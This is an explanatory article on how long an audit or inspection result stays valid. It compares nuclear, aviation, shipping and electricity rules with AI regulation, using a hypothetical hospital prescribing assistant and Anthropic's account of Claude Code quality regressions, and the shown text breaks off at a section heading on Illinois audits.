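# Whether a verified system state remains valid between periodic audits

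## What an audit establishes, and what can change afterwards

An audit is a structured examination of a system, an organisation or a set of accounts against stated requirements. Inspections and acceptance tests do much the same job. In each case, a qualified person examines something, such as a ship, a reactor, a payroll process or an AI model, and records whether it meets the standard on that date. The people who rely on the record (regulators, insurers, customers, patients) mostly want to know whether the system meets the standard today, so they assume that what the auditor found is still true. Every inspected industry makes this assumption, but it is harder to defend for AI systems, because their operators and suppliers can alter them within minutes and an outsider may have no way of noticing.

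In Northern Ireland, it is generally an offence to drive a car of test age on a public road without a current MOT certificate, which is issued after an annual roadworthiness test. The law treats the certificate as current for a year, but the government advises drivers, in nidirect's *The MOT certificate*, that it relates only to the vehicle's testable items at the time of the test and is not "evidence of its condition at any other time".

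Financial auditors work with the same reservation. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of public companies in the United States. Its standard for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting, *AS 2201*, requires the auditor to give an opinion "as of" one specified date. The report must also warn readers against projecting that opinion into the future, because changed conditions may make the controls inadequate or staff may comply with them less. The auditor must also ask management whether anything significant changed between the date of the opinion and the date of the report, since the opinion can become outdated before the report is issued.

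### The basic terms

The *verified state* of a system is the configuration and behaviour that an audit, inspection or test found on a given date. *Configuration* means everything that someone can set in the system. *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as the system's components, each component's settings and the way the components connect. For an AI system, it includes the model version, the standing instructions, the filters, the permissions, the tools and the settings of the software that runs the model.

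A *baseline* is the recorded, approved configuration against which people compare later states. Johnson and colleagues require that it be formally reviewed and agreed "at a given point in time" and altered only through change control. This wording is settled, as NIST's glossary entry for *baseline configuration* contains nearly the same sentence from five other federal documents. A baseline describes how the system should be set, while a verified state is what the auditor found, including the system's behaviour. Changes to the machine do not alter the baseline on file.

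The *audit interval* is the time between two successive checks of the same system. The *validity period* is the time for which a rule lets an audit result count as current. The two are often the same length, as with the MOT, but neither measures how long the result stays true. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, uses the term *temporal validity* for the period over which an audit result remains a true description of what the audited model returns. Facchini treats this as a property of the result, not the model, so if a model improves after an audit, the result still lapses.

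*Change control* is the rule that somebody must review, approve and record a change before anyone makes it. Johnson and colleagues set out nine steps: requesting the change, recording the request, deciding whether the change needs control, analysing its effect on security, testing it, getting approval (usually from a board), having authorised staff carry it out, verifying that they did so correctly, and closing the request.

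Change control supplies the best argument for relying on an old audit. If every change since the audit went through this process, the baseline plus the log of changes describes today's configuration, and a reader of the log can judge whether the old result still applies. The argument fails if even one change is missing from the log. Johnson and colleagues point out that the process can't prevent such changes unless the organisation also restricts who has the technical access to make them, and they call it "not uncommon" for staff to install patches or alter settings outside the process. Some changes are also exempt or approved in advance, and these skip the security analysis.

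### The parts of an AI system that can change separately

An AI system in use has several parts. The *model weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds. The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions sent with each user's request. A *filter* is software that blocks or alters the model's inputs or outputs. *Tools* are other programs the system can call, and *permissions* are settings that control which data and tools it may use and which actions it may take. *Routing* software sends each request to a particular model or server, and *serving* software runs the model and sets defaults, such as how long it reasons before answering. Each part can change while the others stay the same, and different people have the power to change them.

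| Part | Who can usually change it | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer; the deploying organisation, if it holds the weights itself | A retrained version takes over |
| System prompt | The deploying organisation, or the supplier of a finished product | A new line asks for shorter answers |
| Filters | The developer for those in its own service; the deploying organisation or a supplier for those they add | A blocking threshold moves |
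| Permissions and tools | The deploying organisation's administrators; an outside supplier for the tool itself | Read-only access becomes write access |
| Routing and serving software | The developer or a cloud company; the deploying organisation, if it runs its own servers | The default amount of reasoning drops |

Facchini distinguishes organisations that control these changes from those that do not. A firm that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own servers decides when the model changes. When a firm instead calls a model by name over the internet, the provider can change how it serves the same model (version drift) or replace or withdraw the model itself (product drift), and the firm cannot tell from the answers that either has happened. The firm remains accountable for the system even though the provider decides when it changes. Facchini therefore describes an audit result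 for such a model as "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object".

Parts of the programming assistant Claude Code changed separately, on different dates. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traced complaints about worse answers to three changes the company had made. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits made the program seem frozen; it reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March, it changed how the software discarded old reasoning from idle sessions, but a bug caused the software to keep discarding reasoning at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, the company added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers, and it removed the line four days later.

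None of the three episodes involved a change to the model weights, and the API (the interface through which other firms call the models directly) kept working normally. An auditor who tested the models through the API would therefore have found nothing wrong, even though the product was performing worse for its users. An auditor who tested the product itself on 1 March and 1 May would also have missed the problem, because all three episodes fell between those dates. This is the company's own account, and it concerns the quality of code rather than safety. But the dates are specific, the admissions reflect badly on the company, and the same mechanism would apply to a safety filter.

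### Three ways an old result can be wrong

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant that proposes prescriptions. On 1 January an auditor finds that the assistant has read-only access to patient records and that its dose filter, which blocks any dose above a safe maximum, is switched on. The hospital receives a certificate valid for one year. On 1 March a technician gives the assistant write access so that it can clear a backlog of unfiled notes. Nobody revokes the access, and the next audit is ten months away.

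Here the *configuration changed*. The certificate describes the assistant's permissions correctly for 59 days of the year and wrongly for the other 306. The change may also weaken parts of the system that nobody touched. Suppose the filter calculates the maximum dose from the weight in the patient's record, which the assistant can now overwrite. An inspector who checked only the filter would find it switched on with its approved settings, although it no longer protects patients as it did in January. Comparing all the live settings with the baseline would reveal the new permission.

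Now suppose that the technician changed nothing, but in June the hospital began using the assistant on a children's ward, when the auditor had tested it only on prescriptions for adults. The configuration still matches the baseline exactly, but the audit result provides little evidence about what the assistant does on that ward, because the *surroundings or the use changed*. Recent work on AI audits treats such changes as ordinary. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists shifts in the incoming data, users who adapt to the system's outputs, and new uses that nobody intended. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists shifts in user behaviour alongside changes to the model and its software, and warns that a conclusion that was accurate when it was made may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

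*Applied and Filtered* (2026), a fairness audit of a public employment agency, found that the fairness properties of the agency's system changed over time, so nobody could assume that the system had the same properties in 2022 as in 2017. No document recorded any retraining or deliberate intervention between those years. This is good evidence that a system's behaviour can change even when its documentation records no change to it. It is weaker evidence that the system's surroundings alone were responsible, since an unrecorded change to the system could have had the same effect.

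The remaining possibility is that the *audit was wrong from the start*. The hospital's auditor may have tested the dose filter on a training copy of the assistant while the filter was off on the live copy, or the test may have left out a drug that the filter handles badly. The PCAOB's auditing standards account for such gaps. They do not require auditors to perform enough procedures to find every deficiency in a company's controls, and they forbid auditors to report that they noted no lesser deficiencies.

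These cases call for different remedies. Comparing the system with its baseline catches a changed setting. It misses a change in the system's surroundings, because every setting still matches the baseline; only a new test of behaviour under present conditions will find that. If the original audit was wrong, the comparison may do harm, because a faulty setting that the auditor approved is now part of the baseline and will appear correct. More frequent audits do not help either if they repeat the same mistaken test, so the auditor has to use a different one.

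Whether a change counts as configuration or surroundings depends on where people draw the edge of the system. One example is clinical decision support, the older kind of hospital software that shows doctors alerts and reminders. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, a summary on the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's PSNet, lists the causes that investigators found in several closely examined failures: software updates, differences in data fields and codes, rules accidentally switched on or off, and technical problems in other systems. If a neighbouring database adds a new drug code, the team that runs the alerts sees a change in surroundings, but for the hospital as a whole it is a configuration change, and a baseline that covers only the alert software will miss it.

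The same investigators surveyed chief medical informatics officers. Nearly all of their health systems had experienced such malfunctions, most within the previous twelve months. The true figure is probably higher, because these malfunctions often go undetected. At most of these institutions, such software would have failed at least once during a twelve-month certificate.

### Authorised, accidental and deliberate changes

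How a change came about also matters, because that determines where it leaves traces. An *authorised* change went through change control, so it has an entry in the log. The useful check is to read the log, judge each change's effect and repeat the tests whose results it could have affected. Some changes are large enough that the earlier audit result no longer counts (a *material change*), but Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus yet on where that threshold lies for AI.

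An *accidental* change has no entry in the log, because nobody knows that it happened. For example, an update may reset a permission to its factory value, or an administrator may edit the wrong rule. To find such a change, somebody has to compare the running system with the baseline or test what the system does. Authorised changes can also have accidental effects that reviewers miss. The bug in Claude Code arrived in an approved change and got past human and automated code review as well as several layers of tests. Weeks of internal testing found no problem with the prompt line, but a broader set of tests that Anthropic ran afterwards showed a drop of 3 per cent on one evaluation.

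A *deliberate* change is one that a person knowingly makes outside change control. The hospital technician's change is deliberate, though he means no harm. Johnson and colleagues allow someone in his position to make a change before review in an emergency, provided that the board reviews it as soon as is practical. The hospital's real failure is that no review followed. If the technician had wanted to hide the change, he could have restored read-only access on 30 December. The auditor would then have found the approved state on both visits, and neither certificate would have shown the ten months of write access. A log that the technician can edit and an audit whose date he knows give little protection against concealment. The hospital would need limits on who can grant permissions, records that he cannot alter, and unannounced checks.

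### What each kind of evidence can answer

Rules in nuclear power, aviation, shipping, electricity supply and AI show what regulators allow people to assume between checks and which changes end that assumption early, but not whether the assumption is true. Probability theory can be used to calculate how much of the time a system will have an undiscovered fault, given a failure rate and an audit interval, though the result is only as accurate as the failure rate. Field studies of inspected organisations can show whether people keep to the approved state when no inspection is due. Repeated audits of the same AI model measure how far its behaviour moved between two dates, usually without revealing the cause. Accident and incident reports reveal causes, often in great detail, but investigators write them only after something has gone wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often a system drifts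 from its approved state without harm. Tests of monitoring methods show which changes an outsider can detect from a system's answers and which can be found only with access to its configuration.

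## How nuclear, aviation, shipping and electricity rules carry a verified state forward

Regulators of reactors, aircraft, ships and power grids long ago set rules for how long an inspection result remains valid, which events end that validity sooner and who is responsible for noticing them. The American nuclear rules are the most useful to study closely, because the regulator has named the assumption that a verified system remains in that state between inspections and has defined its limits.

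### The presumption of operability

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors in the United States. Each plant has *technical specifications*, a binding document that lists what must work while the reactor runs. Its main entries are *limiting conditions for operation*, which the NRC's *Operability Guidance* defines as the lowest level of function or performance that equipment must have for safe operation. If a plant no longer meets one of these conditions, its operator must shut the reactor down or follow the remedies that the specifications allow. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021) supply the model wording for Westinghouse reactors. In one worked example, the NRC gives staff seven days to repair a failed pump and, if they don't, another 36 hours to bring the reactor to cold shutdown.

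The limiting conditions come with *surveillance requirements*, which are tests, calibrations or inspections that plant staff carry out at stated intervals. The interval depends on what could go wrong. In the model text, staff check every 12 hours that each control rod is at the right height and every 92 days that it moves freely. Before restarting the reactor after each removal of the reactor head, they also check that the rods drop into the core fast enough. A plant may instead set many of these intervals itself under a formal control programme.

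Under the heading "Presumption of Operability", the NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), a chapter of the manual for its inspectors, covers what people may assume about equipment between two tests. Equipment is *operable* when it can perform its safety function and everything it depends on, such as power, cooling water and instruments, can do its part too. A senior reactor operator, a licensed supervisor on the shift, decides whether it is. Once that person has declared a piece of equipment operable, the NRC considers it reasonable to assume that "it will remain operable absent contrary information".

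The same chapter requires plant staff to keep looking for contrary information. They assess operability continuously through rounds, log readings, alarms and scheduled tests. A pump that passes its test in January must therefore still be monitored until its next test in April.

The presumption ends only when someone identifies a condition that has a "substantive (i.e. non-trivial)" effect on what the equipment does, or would have one in an accident. To challenge the senior operator's decision, an inspector needs credible technical evidence that is new or different from what the plant has already considered, not just a question or worry. In the NRC's example, an emergency diesel generator's bearing runs hot during a test, and the senior operator judges that the presumption still holds. An inspector could reopen the matter by pointing to a rising temperature trend that nobody had spotted, or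 to a limit in the manufacturer's manual that is below the temperature that triggers the alarm.

When equipment loses the presumption, the plant must give positive reasons for relying on it, but the equipment does not become inoperable for that reason alone. There is no status between operable and inoperable, so equipment that staff doubt counts as operable until the evidence against it is strong enough. The NRC accepts this even when failure has become more likely, as long as the plant can still show a high degree of confidence in the equipment. The doubter therefore bears the burden of proof at first, and the plant takes it on only after the doubter has found something substantial.

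Contrary information can also come from outside the plant. If a manufacturer discovers a defect and sends a formal notice naming a plant that has installed the part, that plant may lose the presumption. If a similar part has failed at another plant, staff can look for indirect signs of the same fault, or compare running hours and maintenance history with those of that plant.

According to the NRC's commentary on its model specifications, staff must test equipment after maintenance before they declare it operable again. They may return it to use before finishing the tests if the remaining ones need conditions that exist only when the plant is running. Some surveillance tests disable the equipment temporarily, and staff should verify afterwards that they have restored at least the parts they altered. Three Mile Island showed the need for this in 1979, when operators found emergency feedwater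 valves closed that should have been open. Even a temporary fix that keeps faulty equipment running can count as a change to the plant. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, then requires staff to examine the fix's effect on everything else and determines when the plant needs the NRC's prior approval.

The plant itself is responsible for detecting nearly all changes in its state. NRC inspectors check only a sample of its tests, and the NRC's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026) sets the minimum sample at 30 to 35 surveillance and post-maintenance tests a year for most sites. Checking rod positions every 12 hours alone amounts to about 730 tests a year at one reactor. Nuclear News, in *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026), reported a staff proposal that, with changes already approved, would cut annual direct inspection of a typical reactor from 2,018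 hours to 1,245.

### When staff miss a test, or the equipment fails one

Three rules in the specifications, SR 3.0.1 to SR 3.0.3, govern these cases. They distinguish between *meeting* a surveillance requirement, which equipment does when it satisfies the acceptance criteria, and *performing* it, which staff do when they carry out the test.

Under SR 3.0.1, equipment that does not meet the criteria puts the plant in breach of the limiting condition, whether the failure appears during a test or between tests. If a pump passed its January test but staff see in February that it could not deliver the required flow, they cannot rely on the January result and wait for the April test to declare it inoperable. Under the NRC's commentary, staff may assume that equipment is operable when it has met its surveillance requirements, unless they know that it is inoperable or would no longer meet them.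 Because both exceptions depend on what staff know, staff may still assume that equipment is operable when it has a hidden failure, meaning a fault that shows only when somebody tests the equipment or needs it.

When equipment fails a test, the senior operator must immediately declare it inoperable without further analysis, and the time allowed for the remedy starts to run. If the specifications provide no remedy, or staff cannot complete it in time, the general shutdown rule usually applies, and they must begin the shutdown within an hour and reach cold shutdown within 37 hours. Staff may not simply repeat the test until the equipment passes, because the NRC does not accept such a pass as proof of operability unless they have found the cause of the earlier failure or corrected it.

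The rules are more lenient about a missed test. SR 3.0.2 allows most test intervals to be extended by 25 per cent to help with scheduling. If staff discover that they have overrun even the extended interval, SR 3.0.3 lets them delay declaring the equipment inoperable for up to 24 hours or one normal test interval, whichever is longer, so that they can do the test.

Suppose staff test the movement of the control rods on 1 January and then forget the next test, due 92 days later on 3 April. The permitted margin extends the deadline to 26 April. If somebody notices the missed test on 10 May, staff have until 10 August to perform it, because the delay period runs from discovery, not from when the test became overdue. Under the rules, staff could therefore rely on the January result for 221 days, about 2.4 times the interval in the specifications.

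Staff may use this delay only if they reasonably expect the rods to pass. They must evaluate the risk of any delay beyond 24 hours, and the NRC expects them to do the test at the first reasonable opportunity. Their evidence for expecting a pass must be more rigorous the longer it has been since the last test, and it must concern the equipment in question. If staff left a relay contact out of a test, for example, they may cite earlier tests that included that contact or its past successful operation, but they may not rely only on how similar equipment has performed. If the rods fail the test, or the delay runs out before staff do it, the rods become inoperable at once.

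The NRC introduced the allowance in a letter to all operators of the common reactor types, *Sections 3.0 and 4.0 of the Standard Technical Specifications* (1987), because overlooked tests were causing unnecessary shutdowns. The limit was 24 hours at first, and the option of a full test interval came later.

### Aircraft, ships and the grid

A standard airworthiness certificate in the United States has no expiry date. It stays in force as long as the aircraft remains registered and is maintained and altered according to the Federal Aviation Regulations. However, Part 91 of the regulations forbids anyone to fly a typical private aircraft unless it has passed an annual inspection in the preceding 12 calendar months. The period runs to the end of the month, so an inspection on 3 March 2026 is valid until 31 March 2027. Aircraft that carry passengers for hire under Part 91 generally also need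 an inspection every 100 flying hours. A pilot may exceed this limit by up to ten hours to reach a place where a mechanic can do the work, but the extra hours are deducted from the next interval. When nuclear staff use their 25 per cent margin, the next interval is not shortened, because it starts from the day of the late test.

An aircraft's earlier verification no longer holds after maintenance or an alteration. Nobody may fly the aircraft until an authorised person has approved its return to service and entered the work in the records. If the work may have appreciably changed how the aircraft flies, a pilot must also test it in the air before it carries passengers, unless ground tests or inspection show conclusively that there was no appreciable change.

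The owner or operator is responsible for keeping the aircraft airworthy, and the pilot in command must determine before each flight that it is in a condition for safe flight. A pilot walking round the aircraft will see a flat tyre or a loose control surface, but not a crack inside the wing, so neither the pilot's check nor the annual inspection can replace the other.

Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty for ships, a passenger ship's safety certificate lasts at most a year. A cargo ship's main safety certificates can last five years, but they lapse if the owner misses the surveys required in between. After a survey, Chapter I, regulation 11, requires the owner to keep the ship in the condition set by the rules. Nobody may change the structure, machinery, equipment or anything else the survey covered without permission from the flag state,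 the country where the ship is registered. If the ship has an accident or someone finds a defect that affects safety, the master or owner must report it at the earliest opportunity, and the officials who receive the report decide whether the ship needs a new survey.

The shipping rule is stricter than the aviation rule in one respect, because the public authority must give permission before the change. As under the nuclear rule, inspectors start from a presumption that they need evidence to overturn. When a ship calls at a foreign port, they must accept a valid certificate unless they have clear grounds for believing that the ship does not match it.

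These shipping duties do little if someone alters a ship without telling anyone. The electricity industry has a rule to deal with unreported changes. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada, and its standard CIP-010-4 covers changes to the computer systems that help run it. Companies must record a baseline of each important system's operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. They must authorise any change that departs from the baseline, check afterwards that it has not damaged the security controls it could affect, and update the baseline within 30 days.

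For the systems whose failure could do the most harm, companies must also check for changes to the baseline at least once every 35 calendar days and investigate any unauthorised ones. They must carry out a fuller vulnerability assessment at least once every 15 calendar months.

If a hospital had a similar rule and its baseline covered permissions, it would have discovered by early April that the technician had given its AI assistant write access on 1 March. The CIP-010 baseline does not cover permissions, which come under other NERC standards, so a comparison against it would have missed the change.

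### The case for presuming that a state persists

The engineers who wrote these rules were not simply hoping for the best. They had a good argument, and its parts support each other.

Nuclear, aviation, shipping and electricity rules rely heavily on change control to keep a verified state current between audits. In each industry, the people who alter the equipment have to approve or test the result, or get permission from someone else. If they follow the rules, the last audit and the change records made since then together describe the current state of the equipment.

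Some changes happen without anyone making them, such as wear, leaks and chemical drift. Many of these are slow, and engineers have studied them for decades. The NRC justifies checking one reactor safety margin daily on the grounds that the boron concentration it requires generally changes slowly. It allows the equivalent of 31 days at full power between comparisons of measured and predicted core reactivity, because fuel burns down slowly and other instruments would promptly reveal an anomaly. Between comparisons, engineers rely on a calculation of how reactivity should change as the fuel burns, rather than assuming that the core stays as it was at the last test. If the measurement differs from the calculation by more than one per cent, staff have seven days to re-examine the design and safety analysis.

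Staff monitor the equipment's gauges and alarms every day, so they will notice much of what goes wrong with a running pump before the next formal test. Plants also cannot test everything all the time. Some tests take a safety system out of action while they last, and the NRC tells plants to weigh the risk of shutting a reactor down for a missed test against the risk of waiting, so a plant that treated every untested hour as a failure might well be less safe.

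In its 1987 letter, the NRC called it "overly conservative" to treat equipment as inoperable merely because staff had missed a test, since the vast majority of tests show that the equipment works. This is probably right, but the letter gives no figures. The later commentary relies on the more cautious claim that the most probable result of any one test is a pass. That would be true even with a pass rate of only 60 per cent, which would be terrible for an emergency pump.

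The rules alone don't show whether a verified state remains valid between audits, because the same presumption could be written for equipment that hardly ever fails or for equipment that fails every month. Their long life is some evidence that it does, since regulators have had decades to revise them. But the change from 24 hours to a full test interval shows that revisions also respond to the cost of shutdowns.

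### How much of the case applies to an AI service

The answer depends heavily on who runs the model. A hospital can have real change control over its prescribing assistant if it keeps the assistant on its own servers, but it cannot achieve this alone if a provider hosts the model.

A pump manufacturer that finds a design fault can notify the plant, but it cannot rework the installed pump overnight. An AI provider can change its system overnight for every customer at once, and for good reasons, without knowing that the hospital relies on an audit from January. The nuclear presumption rests on the assumption that the plant possesses its equipment. A contract requiring the provider to announce every relevant change in advance would partly solve this problem, though the hospital would have to trust the provider to recognise which changes are relevant to prescribing.

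Model weights do not wear out as a pump does, and a copy that nobody touches will be the same file in ten years. When an AI system does change, though, it tends to change in one step. A bearing may warm up over weeks, which gives an attentive operator time to act, but an administrator can move a filter's blocking threshold between one request and the next, and a test from the previous day will not reflect the change. Engineers also have nothing like the reactor's burn-up curve to predict how an assistant's behaviour should shift as its users and their questions change.

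Daily use of a system helps catch only the faults that people can see. Users of Claude Code noticed that its answers had become worse, and their complaints led the company to look for the causes. A safety filter that has stopped blocking is less likely to draw complaints, because the people it would have stopped now get what they asked for. Similarly, standby equipment in a reactor may appear to be in working order until an emergency. Nuclear regulators require scheduled tests of such equipment rather than relying on operators' rounds.

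The nuclear rule also assigns the decision to a senior reactor operator, who has the training to judge a fault, the relevant information and the authority to declare the equipment inoperable. In the hospital, these are likely to be split among several people. Doctors see the assistant's proposals but not its settings, the technician sees the settings but may never have read the audit, and the provider's engineers know what they recently changed but not what the hospital uses the model for. The hospital could appoint someone and give that person all the information it has, but for a hosted model it would still need the provider's help.

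The argument from experience depends on a record of past tests on the same system, which a hospital that has audited its assistant only once does not have. The hospital might cite good results at other hospitals or with an earlier version of the model. If a plant had missed a test, the NRC would not accept evidence about similar equipment by itself.

The claim that constant testing is impossible is weakest for AI. A hospital can test a dose filter without switching it off, whereas reactor staff must sometimes disable a safety system to test it and so have a much better reason to wait 92 days. Every night, the hospital could send the filter a few hundred dangerous prescriptions for invented patients and compare its live settings with the baseline. This would detect the simpler changes within a day. It would not replace an audit, which may take weeks and in which skilled people look for failures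 that nobody has yet thought to put into a standard test.

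## What AI and software rules say about changes after approval

Regulators can make an approval or audit result lapse after a fixed period (*expiry by date*) or when a specified change occurs (*expiry by event*). New York City uses expiry by date for hiring software, while the European Union relies mainly on expiry by event for high-risk AI. American rules for medical devices and United Nations rules for vehicles also depend on events, but they give manufacturers a way to plan for changes or label them. Illinois will require a yearly audit of the largest AI developers and a report whenever one releases a substantially modified model.

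### New York City's one-year bias audit

Local Law 144 forbids employers and employment agencies in New York City from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people, or how highly it scores them, across sexes and across racial or ethnic groups. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), allows an employer to rely on an audit for one year from its date.

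The guidance lists no change that would end an audit's one-year validity early. If a supplier replaces the model behind a tool in the second month, the employer can keep citing the audit for the other ten. Repeated audits show that suppliers do change hosted models within a year. The employer must make sure that a valid audit exists, and the supplier has no duty to arrange one, although the supplier is usually the one who knows about the change.

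The evidence may also be much older than a year. Auditors normally work from records of the tool's past decisions, and the law sets no limit on the age of those records. An audit dated 1 June 2026 could use decisions from 2024 and still count until the end of May 2027. The employer must publish the source of the data, so a careful reader might notice its age. An employer using a tool for the first time may rely entirely on other employers' records, even if those employers were filling different kinds of job. The new employer can comply with the law before anyone has examined how the tool treats its own applicants.

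### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, which include hiring tools and many medical devices. Before such a system goes on the market, its *provider* (generally the organisation that develops it) must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. The provider carries out some assessments itself, while others need an outside examiner called a *notified body*. The organisation that uses the system is its *deployer*.

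A *substantial modification* ends the assessment's validity, and the Act's *Article 43*, as published by the European Commission, then requires a new assessment, even if the same deployer keeps using the system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) examines how this definition would work in practice. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or advised the series that includes the paper.

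*Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, sets a lower threshold than the definition because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system, rather than only changes that do affect it. A provider unsure whether a new filter had weakened the system would have to reassess it under the recital's wording, but could argue for waiting under the definition.

Certificates from notified bodies also expire. Article 44 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, limits them to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for systems in the Act's own list of high-risk uses. Providers who assess themselves receive no such certificate, so their assessment can remain valid indefinitely unless someone makes a substantial modification to the system.

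The Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and assessed at the start, including the adjustments of a system that keeps learning in use. CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broad to make the first assessment, because a broader one covers more of their later changes. Those changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. For example, a provider who tested a hiring tool with three candidate models could reasonably switch between them, but writing "future model upgrades" in the file would not show how those upgrades behave.

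CERRE's examples show how hard it is to decide whether a change is substantial. In one, a retailer buys an approved system for ranking job applicants, then uses the supplier's own settings page to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The retailer has added no code or data, but different people now get interviews. In another, the supplier replaces the underlying model, which significantly alters the system's accuracy. Whether either change is substantial depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated. CERRE suggests that official guidance should list the kinds of change that can alter a system's risks, including revised system prompts, added tools and reconfigured filters.

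A system can also lose its verified behaviour when somebody changes a different system. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' surgical risk and a second uses those scores to set the threshold for alerts on the ward. The first supplier recalibrates its model under a plan declared in advance, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. The second supplier validated the ward system on the old scores, so the alerts may get worse. Neither supplier has necessarily made a substantial modification, and it is unclear who should reassess the combination.

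The Act requires monitoring between assessments. Under its rules on *post-market monitoring*, providers must collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life and use them to check that it still complies. Deployers must monitor the system in operation and pass relevant information to the provider. This resembles the nuclear operator's duty to keep looking for contrary information.

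None of the high-risk requirements applied yet in October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment bodies. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the 2024 text, a system already on the market when the requirements begin to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A change to an older system may therefore lead to its first assessment rather than invalidate an existing one.

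### Would the hospital's write access count?

Suppose the hospital buys its prescribing assistant as an approved medical device after August 2028, and a technician gives it write access to patient records the following March. The assistant would almost certainly be high-risk, because EU medical device law generally requires an outside assessment of software that informs treatment decisions. A doctor's approval of each prescription would not change this. The Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, treat human oversight as a duty that applies to high-risk systems, not as grounds for exemption.

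Whether the change needs review depends mainly on the supplier's original assessment. If the supplier tested the assistant with write access and documented this as a permitted setting, the technician has only chosen an approved option. If the supplier assessed it only with read access, the change was unforeseen, and the hospital has to ask whether it affects compliance.

It probably does. The assistant can now overwrite the patient's weight, which the dose filter relies on, so a mistaken entry could raise the limit meant to catch the assistant's own errors. This is directly relevant to the Act's requirements for risk management and robustness. CERRE also says that adding functions that let a system use external tools and act more autonomously can affect compliance.

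The hospital could reasonably point out that the technician wanted the assistant to file a backlog of notes, and that the Omnibus excludes functions that serve only efficiency or convenience from the definition of a safety component. Standalone filing software might well fall outside the high-risk rules. But this filing function shares its permissions with a system that proposes drugs, and the draft guidelines call for linked functions to be assessed together when their joint output serves a high-risk purpose. The hospital would have a much stronger argument if it let a separate program access the notes folder and gave the assistant no access to patients' weights.

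The hospital made the change, so it must judge whether the change is substantial, and no official decides this beforehand. If the change is substantial, the hospital becomes the legal provider of the modified assistant and must have it assessed again. The original supplier must cooperate by providing information and technical access. The product-safety guidance that the EU rule draws on does not require repeating tests on parts the change left alone. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a post on the legal blog Data Protection Report, notes that buyers of off-the-shelf tools with a specific function generally can't modify them substantially, which may be why a hospital would not expect to have to make this judgment.

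A public authority can later disagree with the hospital, but only if it learns of the change. CERRE finds no apparent duty on the hospital to tell the original supplier. The Act therefore depends on a technician with a backlog of notes to recognise that a permission setting raises a legal question, and on managers to answer that question against their own short-term interest.

### Planned changes to medical devices and readable labels in vehicles

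When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears an ordinary medical device, the clearance has no expiry date. The maker must normally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the maker initially decides whether a change meets that test. In December 2022 Congress added an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make the planned changes without a new application.

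Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI devices, a plan for changes should include a description of each intended change, a protocol for developing and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. For example, the plan for software that finds fractures in X-rays might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the new version finds at least 95 per cent of fractures in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than the old one. A version that found 93 per cent would fall outside the plan, and the company could not release it under the existing authorisation.

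This is stricter than a general promise to manage changes well, because the regulator sees the test and the pass mark before the company knows the result. It works best for changes that engineers can describe in advance, unlike a hospital's sudden decision to let an assistant write to patient records.

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, governs software updates in vehicles. A manufacturer needs an approval for each type of vehicle and a certificate for its update management system. The certificate lasts at most three years. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must determine whether the new software affects anything the vehicle's approval covers, such as steering or braking. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one.

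The regulation also gives approved software an identifier, the *RXSWIN*, where X is the number of the relevant UN regulation. Steering comes under Regulation 79, so its identifier is R79SWIN. An inspector can read it through the vehicle's diagnostic port, or use declared software versions if the vehicle does not store the identifier. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions that belong to each identifier and must protect the identifier against tampering.

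The identifier changes only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars can therefore show the same identifier while running slightly different software, if the manufacturer judged the difference irrelevant to the approval. The inspector can check which approval is claimed for the car, but still relies on the manufacturer's judgement about updates between approvals. The hospital has no comparable identifier when it calls a hosted model by name. Facchini proposes that every answer from such a model include a record of the exact version that produced it.

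### Annual audits of frontier developers in Illinois

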